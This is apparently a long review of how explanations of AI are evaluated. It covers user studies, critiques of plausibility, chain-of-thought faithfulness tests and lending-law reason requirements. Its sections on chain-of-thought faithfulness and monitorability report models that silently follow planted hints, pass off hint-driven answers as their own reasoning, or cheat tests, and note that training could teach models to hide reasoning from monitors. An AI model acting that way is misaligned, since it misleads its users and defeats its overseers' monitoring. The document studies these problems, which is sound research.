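| Values from similar real cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
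| Values from a counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Values from real cases with chosen outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

No version significantly changed accuracy, but several made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

The accuracy figures are imprecise. The version with the best odds ratio, 1.19, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, their true accuracy with that version could be from about 71% to 84%. People's higher confidence doesn't prove automation bias, since they may have been underconfident before. Evidence that explanations made people follow wrong scores more often would be stronger.

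Still, this experiment doesn't change the conclusion from the earlier ones that explanations affected how people felt about their decisions more clearly than they affected how good the decisions were.

### Whether automatic measures predict human benefit

If a formula could predict which explanations help people, researchers could skip most of these experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim had this in mind when they said formulas should come after experiments with people.

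In the fraud study, the formulas did not predict people's ratings. The two versions with the best insertion scores had the two lowest clarity ratings, and the version with the best deletion score had the lowest rating of all. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analyzed individual cases, controlling for difficulty and experience, they found no positive association between their measures and either clarity or confidence. Confidence was lower when explanations concentrated on a few features, although short explanations are usually assumed to be easier to use.

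Oliveira e Silva and colleagues could not have found a measure that predicts better decisions, because no version clearly produced better decisions. Clarity and confidence are also poor tests of a faithfulness measure, because an accurate explanation of a strange model ought to look confusing. The results show that a good deletion or insertion score doesn't mean an explanation is clear to people, but they don't show that these measures fail to measure faithfulness. The researchers recommend keeping such measures for debugging.

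In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether automatic scores for heatmaps reflect how well people make decisions with them. People classified photographs of everyday objects, from the large ImageNet collection, and photographs of dog breeds, with the help of a model and heatmaps. The heatmaps helped no more than showing people the most similar training photographs. The automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and the model did together.

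People with heatmaps did worse than the model alone at identifying dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart. The heatmaps may not be the only cause. In the apartment experiments, people also did worse than the model, whether or not they saw its formula, because they adjusted predictions that they should have left alone. The right way to judge what the heatmap adds is to compare against a group that sees the model's answer but no heatmap.

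### The case against plausibility

Nauta and colleagues use "coherence" to mean agreement with what people believe, and found that researchers measured it more often than almost anything else. Jin and colleagues argue against this practice in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023). Their objection goes beyond the concern that plausible explanations may be false, since they assume for most of the argument that the explanations are reasonably faithful.

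They dispute the usual reasons for valuing plausibility. One is that it makes the model more transparent, but a plausibility score depends only on the explanation and on what people expect. The same heatmap gets the same score whichever model it came from, so the score adds no information about the model. Another reason is that models should learn to use the features people use. That may be a good aim, but a method that makes every model appear to use those features is a bad way to find out whether a particular model does.

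Jin and colleagues worry mainly about trust, because a plausible explanation makes people more likely to accept a particular output, including a wrong one. They call plausible explanations of wrong outputs "misleading explanations", and these become more common when developers select methods for plausibility. In an experiment they cite, misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

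Judging a model's answers by how plausible their explanations look can make decisions worse. In an invented example, a model gets 80 of 100 diagnoses right. A doctor accepts a diagnosis if its explanation looks plausible, and otherwise makes her own, which is right 70% of the time.

| Share of explanations that look plausible | Correct diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Her own correct diagnoses | Total correct |
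|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, whether the model is right or wrong | 76 | 19 | 3.5 of 5 | 79.5 |
| 90% when it is right, 20% when it is wrong | 72 | 4 | 16.8 of 24 | 88.8 |

A benchmark for plausibility would rank the method in the top row higher, because 95 of its explanations look plausible, compared with 76 for the other method. Yet with that method the doctor does slightly worse than the model alone. A correlation between plausibility and correctness is what helps her. Jin and colleagues recommend aiming for this correlation and treating plausibility as a step towards it. The radiologists in Senoner's experiment may have benefited in the same way.

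Jin and colleagues accept that plausibility can be enough to make an explanation understandable, but deny that it is necessary. This addresses the objection that people must understand an explanation for it to be useful, and that plausible explanations are easier to understand. The bird photograph supports their view. A heatmap that marks the branch is useful because it is implausible, and anyone can understand it.

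The reply is still partly persuasive. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw implausible heatmaps that apparently showed a real fault in the model, but gained little from them, perhaps because they could see where the colours were but not what this implied. Jin and colleagues suggest more expressive forms of explanation, which might state in words that the model relied on signs of age. It seems better to test understanding directly, for example by asking people to predict the model's output, because asking whether an explanation looks reasonable does not measure understanding.

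### Missing controls

Some user studies cannot support conclusions like these. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers that contain user studies. In most of them, the researchers did not compare explanations with a baseline or a placebo, and the participants and tasks had little in common with real users and applications. Most also lacked a discussion of limitations or enough detail for others to repeat the work. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a separate survey, also reports missing details about participants, procedures and measures.

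In these experiments, a baseline group does the same task without explanations. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the model, so it controls for effects that any explanation would have. For example, people may look longer at a case because there is more on the screen, or trust a system more because it appears to justify its output. If 70% of decisions are correct without explanations, 76% with a placebo and 77% with real explanations, six of the seven percentage points gained are not due to information about the model.

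A study of insulin dosing, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, came close to this design. In 10 cases, clinicians saw the model's suggested dose with a false explanation, without being told it was false. The researchers had shuffled the features and their contributions, which kept the format the same, and experts then checked that none of the results happened to be medically plausible. But a false explanation isn't quite a placebo, because it can mislead. If doctors do better with the real explanation than with the shuffled one, the real one may have helped or the shuffled one may have made them do worse. Before seeing any explanation, the clinicians had also chosen a dose with only the model's suggestion, and comparing their later choices with that one can help distinguish the two effects.

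The fraud study had no placebo, but its design partly serves the same purpose. All eight versions used the same chart and wording, and one barely changed confidence (odds ratio 1.02). Merely showing a chart therefore probably didn't raise confidence, so the increases for other versions seem to come from their content.

The choice of cases can also determine the result. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports higher accuracy with explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation they acknowledge. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people trust it more will make them more accurate, including a misleading explanation. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by including wrong advice.

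Even careful experiments often measure an outcome that can't answer the research question. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it covers (15.7%) at low risk of bias. The study it rates as most rigorous randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactuals, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

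Researchers also have little incentive to report failures. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) says that computer science publishing discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially ones that fail, because such papers contain no new method. Published results may therefore make explanations look more helpful than they are.

### Who takes part

The experiments with apartments and chest X-rays recruited participants only in the United States. That is typical of the field, according to Peters and Carman, who reviewed more than 200 user studies in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*. Most of the studies sampled only Western populations and did not consider cultural differences, but still drew conclusions about people in general. Peters and Carman also examined more than 30 literature reviews, most of which did not point out the problem.

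Psychological research has found significant differences between the explanations people give in Western, mostly individualist countries and in non-Western, often collectivist ones. If people also differ in what they count as a good reason, the same explanation of the same model could get a high plausibility score in one country and a low score in another. A ranking of methods by user satisfaction in the United States might therefore not hold in India.

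Differences between audiences probably don't affect the four outcomes equally. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, so it can't vary with the audience, but every test with people also depends on how they read the explanation. Ratings seem the most likely to change. Predictions of a model's output may change less because they have a right answer, although people used to a different style of explanation could still find the one they are given harder to use. Peters and Carman's review shows that researchers have rarely looked for such differences in explanations of AI, so their size is unknown.

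## Tests of the reasons language models give

People's ratings are an especially poor guide when a language model explains itself. The model learned from human text, which is full of reasons, and developers then trained it to give answers that people find coherent and helpful. It can write a sensible reason for almost any answer, whether or not that reason helped produce it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

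The model also has no record of its own computation. It generates the explanation the same way it generates the answer, which may be why Claude described the addition method taught in school after using a different one. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the answer and the explanation are hard to study separately.

A chain of thought is harder to dismiss because the model writes it first and can use it when answering. But Lanham, Chen and colleagues point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that text can come before an answer without causing it. Researchers test whether the text caused the answer by planting a hint in the prompt, damaging the chain of thought, or removing knowledge from the model's weights.

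### Planting a hint

Because researchers can't see the full reason for a model's answer, they supply part of it by adding a hint to the prompt. If the answer changes to match the hint, a complete explanation should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. They biased models' answers, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an expert, and found that the explanations rarely mentioned the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These figures describe models from early 2025, though people still quote them.

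*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with similar hints. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each type of hint, which always suggested a wrong option. Young counted an answer as influenced if it changed to the suggested option. A classifier then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and the reported rate is the share of influenced answers with an acknowledgment.

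Other researchers use a different denominator, which can change the result a lot. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. Without a hint, it gets 140 right and picks the option the hint will suggest on 20 of the other 60. With the hint, it picks the suggested option 80 times.

| Answer without the hint | Answers that match the hint | Texts that acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 20 |
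| Wrong, but not the suggested option | 20 | 4 |
| Already the suggested option | 20 | 0 |

*CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models for faithfulness, counts only answers that changed from right to wrong. By that measure, the model acknowledges 20 of 40 hints, or 50%. Young's method gives 24 of 60, or 40%. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) count every answer that matches the hint, which gives 24 of 80, or 30%. They also measure how often the model follows hints silently. It picks the suggested option without acknowledging the hint in 56 of 200 cases and picks the same option with no hint in 20 of 200, a difference of 18 percentage points.

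So three papers could report the same 200 answers as 50%, 40% and 30% "faithful". The gap would usually be smaller, because Dhoot and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly at least half the time, which leaves few answers in the bottom row.

### Results by model and type of hint

The next table gives Young's results for the five types of hint that add text to the prompt. Two classifiers judged the same answers. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the silent cases as a share of all 2,490 hinted runs for each model instead of as a share of the influenced answers.

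| Model | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and judges | Silent cases as a share of all hinted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 89.9% | 97.6% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 769 | 84.9% | 94.7% | 5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 81.0% | 71.9% | 8% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 75.3% | 96.0% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 12% |
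| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 98.9% | 17% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 900 | 62.8% | 75.1% | 13% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 732 | 60.9% | 67.4% | 11% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 580 | 56.9% | 80.2% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 56.3% | 66.5% | 17% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7% | 37.1% | 15% |

According to Claude, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints far more often than Seed-1.6-Flash (68.3% against 39.7%). But it also followed more than twice as many hints, so it followed more of them without acknowledgement, about 415 against 369. Someone choosing a model to oversee might care more about that count than about the acknowledgement rate. Model size was a poor predictor of the acknowledgement rate.

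DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate of 74.8% is nearly double the 39% from 2025. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the classifier used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The difference therefore isn't good evidence of progress.

The type of hint mattered about as much as the model.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and judges |
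|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata in the prompt lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper by Young, examines why the classifiers disagree. One classifier counts any match for phrases such as "the professor suggested" as an acknowledgement, then has three language models vote on the remaining answers. Claude instead had to decide in every case whether the answer depended on the hint. If a chain of thought mentions the professor and then argues for the same option on other grounds, the phrase search will accept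 it and Claude may not. For the professor hint, the phrase search and voting models accepted 883 answers that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted 2 that they rejected.

The choice of classifier also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the phrase search and judges but seventh with Claude. Dependence seems closer to the meaning of faithfulness than mere mention does, but it is harder to judge from text. Young compared the classifiers with each other, not with human labels, so these results don't establish which is more accurate.

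Most users read only the final answer, where acknowledgements are much rarer. A simpler keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but final answers are also shorter and leave out most of the reasoning, so length alone may explain the difference.

Dhoot and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. After subtracting the no-hint baseline, the rate at which models followed the hint without mentioning it ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but ranked in the middle for failing to mention them. GPT-5.5 failed to mention them most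 often, although it followed them only moderately often. Each model answered only 60 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

### Whether the hint really caused the answer

A model's answers can vary from run to run, so comparing one run with a hint to one without may not show whether the hint mattered. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) ran two small models 500 times on each question, and a third model 200 times, with and without hints. They found that a hint from a given source raised the odds of the suggested answer by a fairly constant factor on average, except where the model was already nearly certain.

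For example, suppose a model picks option C 30% of the time, and a hint multiplies the odds of C by 2.7, raising that rate to about 54%. If researchers run each prompt once without the hint and once with it, the answer will change from something else to C with probability 0.7 × 0.54, or 38%. But the same change would occur 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3) even if the hint had no effect. More than half of the apparent influence could therefore be chance, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint may not be omitting anything.

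Young used settings that remove most of the randomness. Even so, adding a hint changes the wording, and a small change in wording can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to meaning. A useful control would be to add an irrelevant sentence of the same length as the hint.

A model can also acknowledge a hint but explain its effect incorrectly. Guo and colleagues attributed some hints to "my dog", and these raised the odds of the suggested answer about as much as hints from a friend. One model wrote that it must trust the dog's intuition. The odds rose even when the researchers told the model that the source was never right. If a model writes that it followed a professor's hint because of the professor's expertise, that expertise may explain only part of the hint's effect.

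### Omission or falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers who use hint tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. In the terms of Nauta and colleagues, an explanation that omits the hint may be correct but incomplete.

To test this, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 texts per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint, counting only texts whose answer followed the hint. For one small model, Gemma-3-4b, and a hint from a professor, the chance was close to 0.9 with 16 texts. For two Llama models it stayed below 0.5. Generating more texts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in black squares marking an option. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness.

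The 0.9 could come from a model that usually omits the hint. If each text has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. The user normally sees only one text, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. The experiment shows that the model can mention a professor's hint, but it doesn't show that what its other texts do say is accurate.

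Some texts omit the hint and also give a false account of why the model chose its answer. Dhoot and colleagues studied OLMo-3 at four stages of its training. After the model learned from example answers, it often derived the right answer in its text, noted the conflict with the hint and then openly chose the suggested answer anyway. After a further stage, in which the model learned to prefer some answers to others, it followed fewer hints but mentioned them less often. Its texts instead tended to work towards the suggested answer and present it as the result of the model's own reasoning.

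### Damaging the chain of thought

Hint tests show whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer. Researchers can also change the reasoning to find out whether it affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested four changes on a language model with 175 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the beginning and let the model continue, or replaced all of the reasoning with dots.

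In one question, 30% of a population owned at least one television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model had to work out what share of the whole population owned at least four. In its original written reasoning, it multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning. The model continued from the mistake and calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, then chose 4.67%, so in this case the written reasoning clearly affected the answer.

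The results varied a lot by task. Removing the whole text changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Replacing the text with dots gave no better accuracy than removing it, so the benefit didn't come just from extra computing time. Rewording made little difference, which suggests that the phrasing didn't carry hidden information useful to the model. This was a 2023 model, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models tended to do worse on these tests, perhaps because they could answer more questions without the text.

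A low score doesn't prove that a text is false. If a model can answer an easy question without the text, damaging the text won't change the answer, but the text may still correctly describe how the model reached it. A high score doesn't prove that a text is complete, either. A model could follow a hint, write a biased argument for the suggested answer, and then rely on that argument. Damaging the text would then change the answer, so the text would pass without mentioning the hint.

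This probably explains a result that Zaman and Srivastava present as evidence against hint tests. They took texts that did not mention a hint and replaced them with dots. The answer changed for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, and for 60% with one combination of model and hint. Those texts affected the answer but left out one of its causes, so the two tests don't contradict each other.

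### Removing knowledge from the weights

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) object that deleting a sentence from the text doesn't remove the information from the model. If the sentence was "rest is good for health", the model can still use that fact when it answers, so they try to remove the fact from the model itself.

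One test of faithfulness splits the chain of thought into sentences. For each sentence, it briefly trains a fresh copy of the model to make that sentence less likely. The original model and the altered copy then answer the question directly, without a chain of thought. If their answers differ, the sentence counts as faithful, and one such sentence is enough for the whole chain of thought to count as faithful.

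The alteration has to be precise, because a badly damaged model would also change its answers. Tutek and colleagues check that the sentence has become less likely, that answers to 20 other questions from the same data set stay the same, and that performance on a general knowledge test doesn't fall. For the Llama and Mistral models, about 95–98% of the other answers stayed the same on average, and general performance fell by at most 0.2 points.

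Tutek and colleagues call the resulting rate a lower bound on faithfulness, because the training may fail to remove the knowledge or the model may have another route to the same answer. But the rate can also be too high if alterations change answers by accident. If each alteration changes 3% of unrelated answers, a text with five sentences has about a 14% chance of at least one accidental change (1 − 0.97⁵). The rate is a true lower bound only if the changes come from removing the knowledge they meant to remove, which they state as an assumption.

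The test also works only on some tasks. It requires the model to answer without a chain of thought, so it can't assess reasoning that the model needs to write down. It is hard to apply to mathematics and computer code because making a particular number or plus sign less likely may affect many unrelated calculations without removing the step in question.

People didn't find the sentences that mattered most on this test especially plausible as explanations.

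### Training for one measure and checking the others

If these tests all measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with their FaithMATE framework in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They generated several chains of thought per question and scored them with one measure. They then trained the model either on the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and scored the trained model with all the measures.

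The table shows the results for Llama 3.1-8B on a set of science questions. Each score is the average fall in the probability of the original answer when researchers damage or reword the text. Higher scores are better for damaged text, but the ideal score for reworded text is 0 because the answer should stay the same.

| The model trained for | Cutting short | Adding a mistake | Replacing with dots | Rewording |
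|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Cutting short | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Replacing with dots | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Rewording | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training a model for the test that adds mistakes to its reasoning nearly doubled its score on that test, but slightly worsened its scores on the tests that cut the reasoning short or reword it. Training for the test that replaces the reasoning with dots improved the cutting-short score more than training for the cutting-short test itself.

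Training a model to improve on one of these four measures also improved another in 96 of 144 cases, across three small models, two data sets and two training methods. If training moved the other measures at random, about 72 would improve. The rewording measure got worse in 8 of the 12 cases in which the model was trained to improve on the added-mistakes measure. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model that becomes more sensitive to changes in its text may also react to changes that don't matter.

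Training for the unlearning test carried over better to other measures, improving them in 47 of 55 cases. Training for one of the four damage tests also improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Sun and colleagues therefore consider the unlearning test the more reliable target. Most gains were small, though, often a few hundredths on scales with a maximum of 1.

These results show which measures change together, but not which are right, because Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard. They also attribute most of the shared gains to texts that agreed better with the final answer. In one example, the original text gave reasons against the option the model chose, while the text after training supported it. That is an improvement, but a text can support an answer without being the reason for it. Sun and colleagues left out the hint test because its results depend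 so much on the classifier. Sun (2026) includes the study in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, and argues there that no single measure is enough for every task.

### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that the existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. They mainly criticize tests that alter the input. These tests assume that similar inputs get similar answers only when the reasoning is similar, and that each part of the input contributes independently. But a language model may answer differently when someone runs the same prompt twice or removes a comma. It may also ignore the input, rely on what it learned in training and still call, for example, a review negative after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion.

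The first two problems need better experiments, with repeated runs and harmless changes for comparison. These take more work, but Guo and colleagues show they are possible, at least with small models. The third objection partly supports the tests. If a model explains its answer by citing words that turn out not to affect it, the test has found a fault in the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues concede.

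They would prefer to evaluate whether self-explanations help people act. They also write that acting on an unfaithful explanation isn't safe, so researchers would still need to measure faithfulness. Their suggestion to treat self-explanations as arguments is more convincing. A doctor can check whether the symptoms a model cites support its diagnosis, regardless of how the model reached it. The argument has to be sound for this purpose, but it doesn't have to be faithful.

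In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view and argue that developers should train models so that their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. If a model writes that it would refuse one request but not another, researchers can send it both requests and check whether it does. The training score is 0 if the description matches the behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. Researchers don't have to define the model's "true" reasoning, because they only compare its outputs with each other.

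Training can raise the consistency score by correcting the model's description of its behaviour or by changing the behaviour to fit the description. Both may be useful, but only a corrected description helps someone understand the model as it was before training. A model could also score well by giving descriptions too vague to be wrong. Pres and colleagues recommend keeping an ordinary training objective alongside the consistency score to prevent trivial solutions like this. As with input perturbation, a description can match the model's behaviour without matching the reasoning behind it.

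Training a model on a measure also makes that measure less useful as a test. Zaman and Srivastava warn that training models to mention hints may get them to do so without making what they write reflect their reasoning any better.

### Monitorability

A chain of thought can be useful for oversight even if parts of it are unfaithful. Monitorability is whether the text reveals enough for a person or another model to catch a particular behaviour. If a model writes that it will make a program pass its tests by storing the expected answers, a monitor can catch the cheating even if the rest of the text misdescribes how the model wrote the code. A text could also omit the fact the monitor needs even though every sentence in it is true. A model can therefore be monitorable for one behaviour and not for another.

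Emmons, Jenner and colleagues proposed in 2025 that monitoring a model's written reasoning should work best when the behaviour is difficult. If the model can't do the necessary computation without writing it down, the evidence has to appear in the text. They found support for this in Google's Gemini models by replacing a simple hint with a calculation that gave the suggested answer.

Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. When the hint required a calculation, the rate at which most models followed it without acknowledging it fell close to the no-hint baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always acknowledged them in its text. These results are encouraging for monitoring, though the experiment can't show whether models failed to work out the hints or were less likely to follow them after reasoning about them explicitly.

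Difficulty also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared how accurately models could work out hints with and without a chain of thought. When the hint was a long multiplication, most models needed the chain of thought, and GPT-5.5's accuracy was 44 to 56 percentage points higher with it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the difference was at most 12 points. A task that one model can't do without writing out its reasoning may not require this of another, and a more capable model may need to write down less.

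Models often wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need to. The rate of silent hint-following was at most 30% for every combination of model and type of calculation, including where the model could work out the hint without any text. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that current training encourages models to write out their reasoning. But nobody had told these models to conceal anything, and developers who penalise suspicious reasoning during training could teach them to leave it out. The study measured only whether the reasoning appeared in the text, not whether a monitor would have understood it.

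## Explanations in credit and medicine

In the United States, a person who is denied a loan gets a letter giving a few reasons for the decision. A clinician who uses AI to read an X-ray may get a heatmap. The same attribution method could produce both explanations, but the applicant and the clinician want to know different things. A test that suits one explanation may be useless for the other.

### The duty to give reasons

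The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to state its "principal reasons" or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Congress added this duty in a 1976 amendment, and it also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation.

According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can name only factors the system scored, and it can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the denial letter must name it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

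Shanklin and colleagues read this as a legal requirement that explanations be faithful, and they find support for that reading in the law's purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, which works only if lenders can't give an innocuous reason in place of the real one. The letter is also meant to help applicants improve their record or correct mistakes in it.

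The required statement is brief, though. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The CFPB also considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. So an applicant learns which factors mattered most, but not how much each one mattered, and sometimes not whether it was too high or too low.

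The reasons also have to explain the whole decision, and the model may be only part of it, so an explanation that is faithful to the model can still be the wrong explanation of a refusal. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the CFPB requires the reasons to come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model scored the same factors. If the score is inconclusive and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons have to come from both stages.

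### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to choose the reasons when a machine learning model makes the decision. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. The model estimates the probability p that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above a threshold. The procedure has four steps:

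1. Group features that measure nearly the same thing, such as the number of late accounts and the amount overdue.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the groups.
4. Name the groups with the largest shares.

The score f is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), so a higher score means a riskier applicant. With two groups, let a₁ and a₂ be the applicant's values and r₁ and r₂ the reference values. The first group's share is then

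½ · {[f(a₁, a₂) − f(r₁, a₂)] + [f(a₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)]}.

This is the effect of switching the first group from the reference values to the applicant's, averaged over the second group's two settings. With more groups, the procedure calculates Shapley values with the reference profile as the baseline. It needs 2ᴷ model runs for K groups, or about a million for 20 groups, which Nair and colleagues consider manageable.

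The test used simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers with 10 features each. The model was a neural network, built so that each of six features could push the risk in only one direction. The risk threshold for refusal was 25%. The reference profile had the 75th-percentile value of every feature and a risk of 1.6%. For two refused applicants, the table shows how the procedure divided the difference from the reference risk among the features.

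| Group of features | Applicant with a risk of 29.4% | Applicant with a risk of 85.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Use of available credit | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

The first applicant's letter would list length of credit history and credit inquiries (lenders' requests to see a credit record). The second applicant's letter would list late payments and length of credit history.

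Nair and colleagues argue that all credit models should have constraints on direction like those in the example. These constraints also help applicants. If more inquiries can only raise the predicted risk, an applicant whose letter lists "credit inquiries" knows that fewer would be better, even though the letter doesn't have to include the direction.

### Which features to group

Without grouping, the four largest shares for the second applicant belong to two counts of late accounts, the amount overdue and the length of credit history, so three of the four reasons in the letter would be about late payment. Grouping also avoids running the model on odd combinations, such as several late accounts with nothing overdue, where its output is unreliable.

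But a group of features can be too broad to serve as a reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group about revolving credit, such as credit cards. A large share for this group doesn't show whether the applicant's problem was a high balance, a low credit limit or using too much of the limit, so the lender still has to decide which of these to put in the letter to the applicant.

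The same paper points out that a group's share generally differs from the sum of its features' separate shares. In the Wells Fargo example, the second applicant's three late-payment features had separate shares that added up to 4.546, but their share as a group was 4.476. The share for length of credit history rose from 1.565 to 1.785, even though it was a single feature both times. These changes didn't affect which reasons came first, but similar changes could if two reasons had close shares.

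### Which approved profile to compare with

The shares always add up to the difference between the two scores. As *Conditional Weight of Evidence* also notes, this doesn't show that the lender compared the applicant with the right profile.

The first applicant's log-odds were −0.876 and the threshold was about −1.099, so the application failed by 0.22. The reference profile's log-odds were much lower, at −4.117. The procedure therefore divided up a difference of 3.24, of which only 7% separated the applicant from approval, while the rest separated a barely acceptable applicant from a very good one.

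Nair and colleagues discuss several alternatives without settling on one. A lender could use the median of each feature, the closest profile that the model would approve, or the closest approved profile that differs only in features the applicant can change. They warn that the closest profile varies between applicants, which may be hard to explain to customers, and that the threshold's position in the data is itself an estimate.

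The choice can change the main reason for a refusal even in a simple model. Suppose each year of credit history lowers the log-odds by 0.1 and each recent inquiry raises them by 0.3. A refused applicant has 3 years of history and 4 inquiries.

| Compared with | Their average history and inquiries | Share for history | Share for inquiries | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who barely passed | 5 years, 1 inquiry | 0.2 | 0.9 | Inquiries |
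| All applicants | 14 years, 2 inquiries | 1.1 | 0.6 | History |
| A very good profile | 23 years, 0 inquiries | 2.0 | 1.2 | History |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting favours a profile tied to the approval standard, preferably close to the threshold. A refusal letter explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and the applicant needs to know where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the CFPB's interpretation also compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people at or just above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, although its published example doesn't use one.

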